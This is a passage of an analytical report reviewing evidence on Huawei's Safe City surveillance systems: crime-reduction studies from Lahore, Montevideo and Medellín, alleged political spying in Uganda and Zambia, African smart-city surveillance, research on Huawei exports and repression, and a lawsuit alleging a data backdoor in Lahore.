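Feroze's data on investigations are more informative. From 2018 to 2023, the Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the system, supplied camera evidence in only 6 to 14 percent of Lahore's registered street crime cases each year. Feroze surveyed 100 police investigators about why they did not use the cameras more. Forty-two percent blamed their workload and 28 percent blamed cumbersome procedures, two problems that better cameras would do little to fix. Thirteen percent mentioned broken cameras. To get footage, an investigator had to visit the centre, hand in their phone and wait for an officer to find the recording.

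Tariq and colleagues avoided the problem of unregistered crime by using calls to Lahore's emergency number, 15. They used interrupted time series analysis, which means estimating the trend before a change, extending it forward and measuring how far the actual numbers depart from it. They found a statistically significant reduction in street crime in the short run but none in the long run. They suggested that the authorities might have implemented the technology poorly, or that cameras on only a few major roads were not enough.

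Lahore's emergency-call data are better evidence than the annual totals, and they come from a Huawei system. But emergency calls can change for reasons other than crime. The Safe City centre also answers the city's emergency line, and if that service improved, residents may have called more often, which could hide a lasting fall in crime.

In March 2026 the Punjab authority claimed a much larger success. APP's *PSCA system, smart policing reduce crime rate in Lahore by 74pc* (2026), from Pakistan's state news agency, reported that monthly crime cases had fallen from 4,272 in January 2025 to 1,108 in February 2026. That is a fall of 74 percent, or 71 percent in cases per day, because February is three days shorter than January. January 2025 does not seem to have been unusually high, since March 2025 had 4,522 cases.

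The baseline is a bigger problem because Lahore had already been using the cameras for at least seven years by January 2025, so the comparison cannot show what installing them achieved. The authority also credited a joint strategy with the Lahore police and the province's Crime Control Department, and did not estimate the cameras' effect separately. Even the reduced figure of 1,108 cases a month is almost four times the 2018 average in Feroze's street crime data, although the authority may be counting a wider range of offences.

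### Studies of cameras in other cities

Researchers have had more success measuring the effect on crime where cities installed cameras gradually and shared exact data on where and when they did so. In *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime*, Munyo and Rossi (2018) studied Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, from 2012 to 2014. They divided the city into 10,868 street segments, of which 277 had police-monitored cameras by the end of that period. They compared changes in crime between segments that already had cameras and segments that did not yet have them.

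Crime fell by about 19 percent in the monitored segments. The effect appeared within a month of installation, and the monitored and comparison segments had followed similar trends beforehand. Assaults and domestic violence did not change, as one would expect if the cameras caused the drop, since these crimes mostly happen indoors. Theft and robbery in monitored areas were also about 20 percent lower than predicted from data on places outside Montevideo.

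Munyo and Rossi found no sign that crime had moved elsewhere. Theft and robbery also fell by about 18 percent in unmonitored parts of the city, which they interpreted as a benefit spreading from the cameras. A general improvement in the capital's policing could have produced the same drop. Munyo and Rossi also cautioned that police had stepped up patrols in the camera areas, so their estimates measure the combined effect of cameras and patrols.

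In Medellín, Colombia, the authorities chose 587 camera sites at once but installed 448 of the cameras over two years, in an order that depended on permits and logistics. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, used the delays as a natural experiment. Reported crime fell by 19 percent within about 120 metres of a new camera, with property crime falling by 17 percent and violent crime by 26 percent. They found no clear evidence that crime moved to nearby streets, although they noted that small shifts would be hard to detect.

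The city did not hire more camera operators during the expansion, so the number of cameras per operator rose from about 32 to 69. Arrests did not clearly change. Gómez and colleagues concluded that the cameras worked mainly by discouraging offenders, who did not know that operators were unlikely to be watching. In Medellín the effect grew stronger over the study period, but it could still fade if offenders found out how unlikely they were to be watched, as the Lahore result might suggest.

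Gómez and colleagues listed earlier evaluations from elsewhere, some of which found significant falls in crime of 18 to 57 percent and others increases of up to 24 percent. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, a 2019 systematic review of 40 years of research by Piza, Welsh and colleagues, found a modest but significant decrease overall. The effects were largest and most consistent in car parks, and schemes with active monitoring did better than passive ones. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has low confidence in this one, so the exact size of the average effect is uncertain.

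A 2020 analysis of 76 studies by the same four researchers again found the biggest reductions in crime where security personnel operated the cameras. The analysis included only studies with crime figures from before and after installation for both the camera area and a control area. None of Huawei's claim about Kenya, the brief's reply or Bloomberg's figures for Pakistan would have met that requirement.

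These studies suggest that Huawei's cameras can sometimes reduce crime. They don't show that a citywide Safe City does, because they measured the effect of cameras on particular streets, while a Safe City also includes communications, software and emergency dispatch. A system could also shorten response times without reducing crime, and only dispatch records would show that. The brief's finding that Huawei's claims were hard to verify therefore still holds, but it doesn't mean that the systems fail.

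The police and Huawei probably have the records needed for a proper test, such as when and where each camera was installed and what crimes were reported nearby. Hillman told Bloomberg that the burden of proof falls at least as much on the governments that buy the systems, which "should be asking these questions and checking promises against actual performance".

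## Privacy, foreign access to data and political misuse

The CSIS brief contains no separate warning about privacy. Hillman and McCalpin's own warnings, about lock-in and foreign data, concerned Huawei's long-term position. They expected Huawei to use foreign data "to improve its technology", which is a narrower concern than the Chinese government reading another country's police files. Their only point about misuse was the one about local laws and institutions.

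Hillman told Bloomberg Businessweek that governments and citizens who "give up privacy and money for these systems" should insist on public monitoring of whether they receive the safety they were promised. This monitoring would expose a system that failed to reduce crime, but not necessarily one that the police used against the opposition.

### Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia

The best-known allegation of political misuse, which Feldstein cited, concerns Huawei technicians in Uganda and Zambia. The Wall Street Journal (2019) published it in August, three months before the brief.

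The Ugandan target was Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. According to Ugandan security officials, a police surveillance team spent days in 2018 trying and failing to get into his WhatsApp and Skype messages with spyware. The team then asked for help from Huawei technicians who worked in the same offices, and they got into Wine's WhatsApp group within two days. The authorities stopped his planned street rallies and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

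Officials in Zambia named two Huawei experts who worked in a surveillance unit at the telecoms regulator. They said the two had located bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site and had stayed in constant contact with the police sent to arrest the bloggers.

Huawei rejected the allegations completely, saying that an internal investigation had cleared its employees and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. Both governments also denied the report, and the Chinese embassy in Kampala called it fake news, according to AFP's *Uganda, Zambia deny Huawei helped spy on political opponents* (2019).

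The Ugandan account rests on unnamed officials and internal police documents, seen by the newspaper, that named the engineers. The Zambian account has some on-the-record support from the ruling party, which had posted on Facebook in April 2019 that police working with "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked and arrested the bloggers. The party's spokesman then told the Wall Street Journal that the regulator worked with Huawei to stop people spreading "fake news". These statements are hard to reconcile with the government's flat denial, although the party may have exaggerated its successes.

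The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing had spied on anyone in Africa, or that Huawei executives in China had known of the operations. It also found nothing particular about Huawei's network technology that had made the operations possible. Feldstein said the findings suggested that Chinese companies were pushing "a specific kind of surveillance agenda" and were not motivated only by money. That is a lot to infer from the actions of a few technicians in two countries, and in his own inventory, published a month later, he left open the question of Beijing's intentions.

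The officials described breaking into phones and social media accounts, and neither case involved Safe City cameras. Huawei said it had never sold a Safe City system in Zambia. The reports are more relevant to the company's claim that it only supplies and maintains technology that the police operate. If the reports are accurate, Huawei employees in both countries did much more than that.

Western and Israeli companies have sold similar tools. Ethiopia's government acquired the spyware FinSpy from the British-based Gamma Group, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019). Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found evidence of the Israeli-made spyware Pegasus in Uganda and Zambia. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, argued that this record makes American warnings about China look selective to many of the governments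 they are meant to persuade.

### Misuse of camera systems

Francois describes a May 2016 report in a Kenyan newspaper, The Nairobian, which alleged that a private auctioneer had colluded with a senior traffic officer at Nairobi's Safe City command centre to track down people who had defaulted on loans and seize their property. The allegation comes from one newspaper and concerns a single scheme, run for private profit. Kenya had no specific data protection law at the time. The Oxford researcher Iginio Gagliardone told Francois that the risk of criminal as well as political misuse was high in countries with weak checks on the police.

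The broadest survey of misuse is *Smart city surveillance in Africa*, released in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute. Its researchers report on 11 countries they know well: Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Open Society Foundation funded the work, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*.

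The researchers found that the 11 governments had spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking. Nigeria spent more than $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million, according to a press release carried in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa*. The total is a minimum because the researchers had no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine. It also includes spending on other Chinese suppliers, so it does not show how much Huawei earned.

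Almost none of the countries had a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the survey and runs a digital rights organisation in Uganda, said none had a legal framework that could balance security against basic rights. The survey also found that all 11 lacked adequate ways for people to seek redress for errors or abuse, according to ADF Magazine, a US Africa Command publication.

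The evidence of political targeting is less consistent. In CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wakabi said that Uganda and Zimbabwe were using surveillance systems, including facial recognition, to identify and monitor protesters and opposition leaders, even after protests had ended. The press release reported only that government critics in Zimbabwe "fear" such targeting. In Mozambique, the researchers found smart cameras where the opposition is concentrated. That could be deliberate, but opposition supporters often live in large cities, where police would probably put cameras anyway.

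Wakabi also described a chilling effect, in which activists and journalists stay away from protests because they expect the police to identify them later. This harm depends on what people believe about the cameras, so it can occur even where the equipment is basic or broken.

Nyabiage reported in *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries. The survey therefore has no comparison group. Although it can document abuses, it cannot show whether these governments monitor protesters more than they would have without the equipment.

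### Does Huawei's technology increase repression?

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), Carter and Carter, two political scientists at the University of Southern California, tried to answer that question using records of 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. The projects were worth about $1.6 billion. The records came from AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese development finance.

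Carter and Carter first found that countries with larger populations, lower incomes and existing Chinese aid received more projects. Once they allowed for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei technology, and natural resources and coup attempts made no difference either. This fits the brief's suggestion that affordability matters to buyers. Facial recognition may be different. Carter and Carter cited work by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese exports of it went disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest.

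To measure the effect on repression, they had to estimate what would have happened in each country without Huawei. They used a method called generalized synthetic control, which works in three steps:

1. A statistical model learns how repression changed over time in countries that received no Huawei projects.
2. For each recipient, the model finds the combination of those patterns that best matches its record before its first project, using at least five years of data.
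3. The model extends that combination into later years as a prediction. The gap between the prediction and what actually happened is the estimated effect.

Carter and Carter did this separately for autocracies and democracies, comparing each recipient only with countries of the same type. They took their measures of repression from V-Dem, an academic project in which experts rate each country's political conditions. The table shows their estimates for countries that received at least $250,000 of Huawei technology, the lowest of the five thresholds they tried. A positive number means more repression.

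| Form of repression | Effect in autocracies | Effect in democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking political websites | +0.28 | +0.14 |
| Internet shutdowns | +0.32 | −0.12 |
| Monitoring of social media | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| Arrests for online posts | +0.19 | −0.09 |

All four estimates for autocracies are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Carter and Carter put the increases in website blocking, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the increase in arrests at about 10 percent. Those figures fit the larger transfers best. For website blocking, where the gap is about 2.2 points, the effect is 13 percent of the gap at the $250,000 threshold and 22 percent at $10 million. Effects generally took a year or two to appear, and the effect on shutdowns reached about 35 percent of the gap after ten years.

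The article's summary reports "no effect" in democracies, but its conclusion more accurately reports no "clear or consistent" effect. Website blocking rose slightly in democracies, and the rise was statistically significant at the lowest threshold. For social media monitoring, the estimates for autocracies and democracies are close enough at every threshold that the difference could be due to chance. The contrast is much clearer for shutdowns, which increased in autocracies but not in democracies.

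Carter and Carter also compared democracies. Those with active civil societies, working courts and free media were less likely to use Huawei technology for repression. Where these protections were weak, the most common forms of repression were shutdowns and social media monitoring. These results, which Carter and Carter called preliminary, are some of the best evidence for the brief's claim that local institutions shape how a system is used.

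Carter and Carter cited Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, as an example of such protections working. Its president quietly set up a unit in 2018 that compiled citizens' confidential data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, several officials resigned, and the president disbanded the unit. Carter and Carter did not say that the unit had used Huawei equipment, so the case shows how institutions can restrain a government but not how they restrain this technology.

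The finding for autocracies held up against several other explanations. General growth in internet and telephone access did not lead to more repression, and neither did Chinese aid or weapons. If V-Dem's experts had simply assumed that a Chinese presence meant more repression, one might expect aid and weapons to show the same effect. It is harder to exclude the possibility that a government that has already decided to tighten control may buy Huawei equipment as part of its plan, and might have bought from another company if Huawei had not been available. Carter and Carter accounted for protests, coups and elections, but they could not observe a government's plans.

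The study also does not test the effect of Safe Cities. Communications projects, which include both ordinary telecoms networks and surveillance equipment, made up 90 percent of the value of the projects it covers. Indonesia received the most, $391 million, of which $300 million was credit for its state-owned telephone company. All four measures of repression concern the internet, not how police use street cameras. Carter and Carter thought that Safe City equipment was "almost certainly" more likely to help repression than, for example, computer training for students, but they did not have enough detail about the contracts to check.

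The AidData records are probably far from complete. Their worldwide total of $1.6 billion is less than the $2 billion that the Institute of Development Studies found in 11 African countries, although the African figure covers more suppliers and later years. Carter and Carter argued that missing projects would make the effect look smaller than it is, because some countries that had received Huawei technology would be in the comparison group.

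### The Lahore data lawsuit

The most specific allegation that Huawei itself obtained Safe City data comes from Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), a small California software company that had worked with Huawei on the Lahore system and sued it in a US federal court in August 2021. BES alleged that Huawei had made it set up a system in China that gave Huawei access to sensitive information about Pakistani citizens and officials, according to Trade Chronicle's *there is no evidence Huawei ever implanted any backdoor in its products*. In its complaint, BES called the software "a backdoor from China into Lahore", according to Arab News' *Huawei accused of stealing trade secrets, spying in Pakistan*.

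In the lawsuit, BES also said that Huawei had never paid it for some software and was misusing its trade secrets in other Safe City projects. The two companies had already been fighting in Pakistani courts for three years, according to Today's General Counsel's *U.S. Tech Company Sues Huawei Over Pakistani Project* (2021). BES had inside knowledge of the project but also a financial interest in the dispute.

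Huawei replied that there was no evidence it had ever put a backdoor in its products, and that arbitration was still under way. The reply only partly answers the allegation, since a separate system in China could give Huawei access to Lahore's data without a backdoor in the products it sold. Press coverage from 2021 reports no ruling or settlement, so the backdoor remains an allegation.

Even if BES was right about the access, that would not show that Huawei used the data to improve its technology, as the brief predicted, or passed it to the Chinese government. A company that maintains a command centre usually needs some technical access to it. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that no government had ever asked him or the company for "improper information".

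Outsiders have few ways to check such assurances. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's Safe City contract in Mauritius required the police and the national telecoms company to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked questions. Wakabi said even parliaments rarely know how these systems store data or who can see it. In his survey, he recommended that governments negotiate contracts that limit data sharing across borders.

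### Broken cameras, loans and lock-in

The brief warned of lock-in because of the cost of replacing Huawei's equipment, but keeping it running can also be a problem. Islamabad's system cost roughly $51,000 per camera, including the command centre, yet half the cameras were out of order within about three years. Bloomberg Businessweek did not give the cause, which could have been faulty equipment, poor maintenance or a lack of money. Some of the police investigators Feroze surveyed in Lahore also mentioned broken cameras.

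Bloomberg also connected the Safe City projects to Pakistan's debts. In 2019 the country received a $6 billion bailout from the International Monetary Fund, and over the next three years it owed China more than twice as much as it owed the fund. However, much of the Chinese-financed construction was for power plants, roads and railways. Islamabad's cameras cost little by comparison, and Bloomberg could not establish what all eight Pakistani projects cost.

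Loans tied to Chinese equipment, like the financing Feldstein described in Mauritius, are typical of African projects. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gave an example from researchers at the Institute of Development Studies. The Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, might lend $250 million on favourable terms, on condition that the government buys cameras from Hikvision and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. Wakabi said such loans make the systems affordable at first but leave governments dependent on foreign companies for maintenance, management and upgrades.

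Kenya borrowed from the same bank to pay for its system. Jili wrote that the government wanted to show the public it was acting after Al-Shabaab's 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping mall, and that the hurried loan arrangements weakened competition, transparency and accountability. A government that borrows this way may never learn what a rival supplier would have charged. Kenya may still have got a good price, since Huawei's telecoms equipment can be up to 30 percent cheaper than its competitors', according to Carter and Carter.

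None of this directly tests the brief's prediction that replacement costs would keep customers from leaving Huawei. Kyrgyzstan's switch to a Russian company doesn't either, because its government left the Huawei project before there was a system to replace. The cameras may be fairly easy to replace, because Huawei's systems often include other companies' equipment. Replacing the command centre and its software would probably be harder, and a government would still have to repay the original loan.
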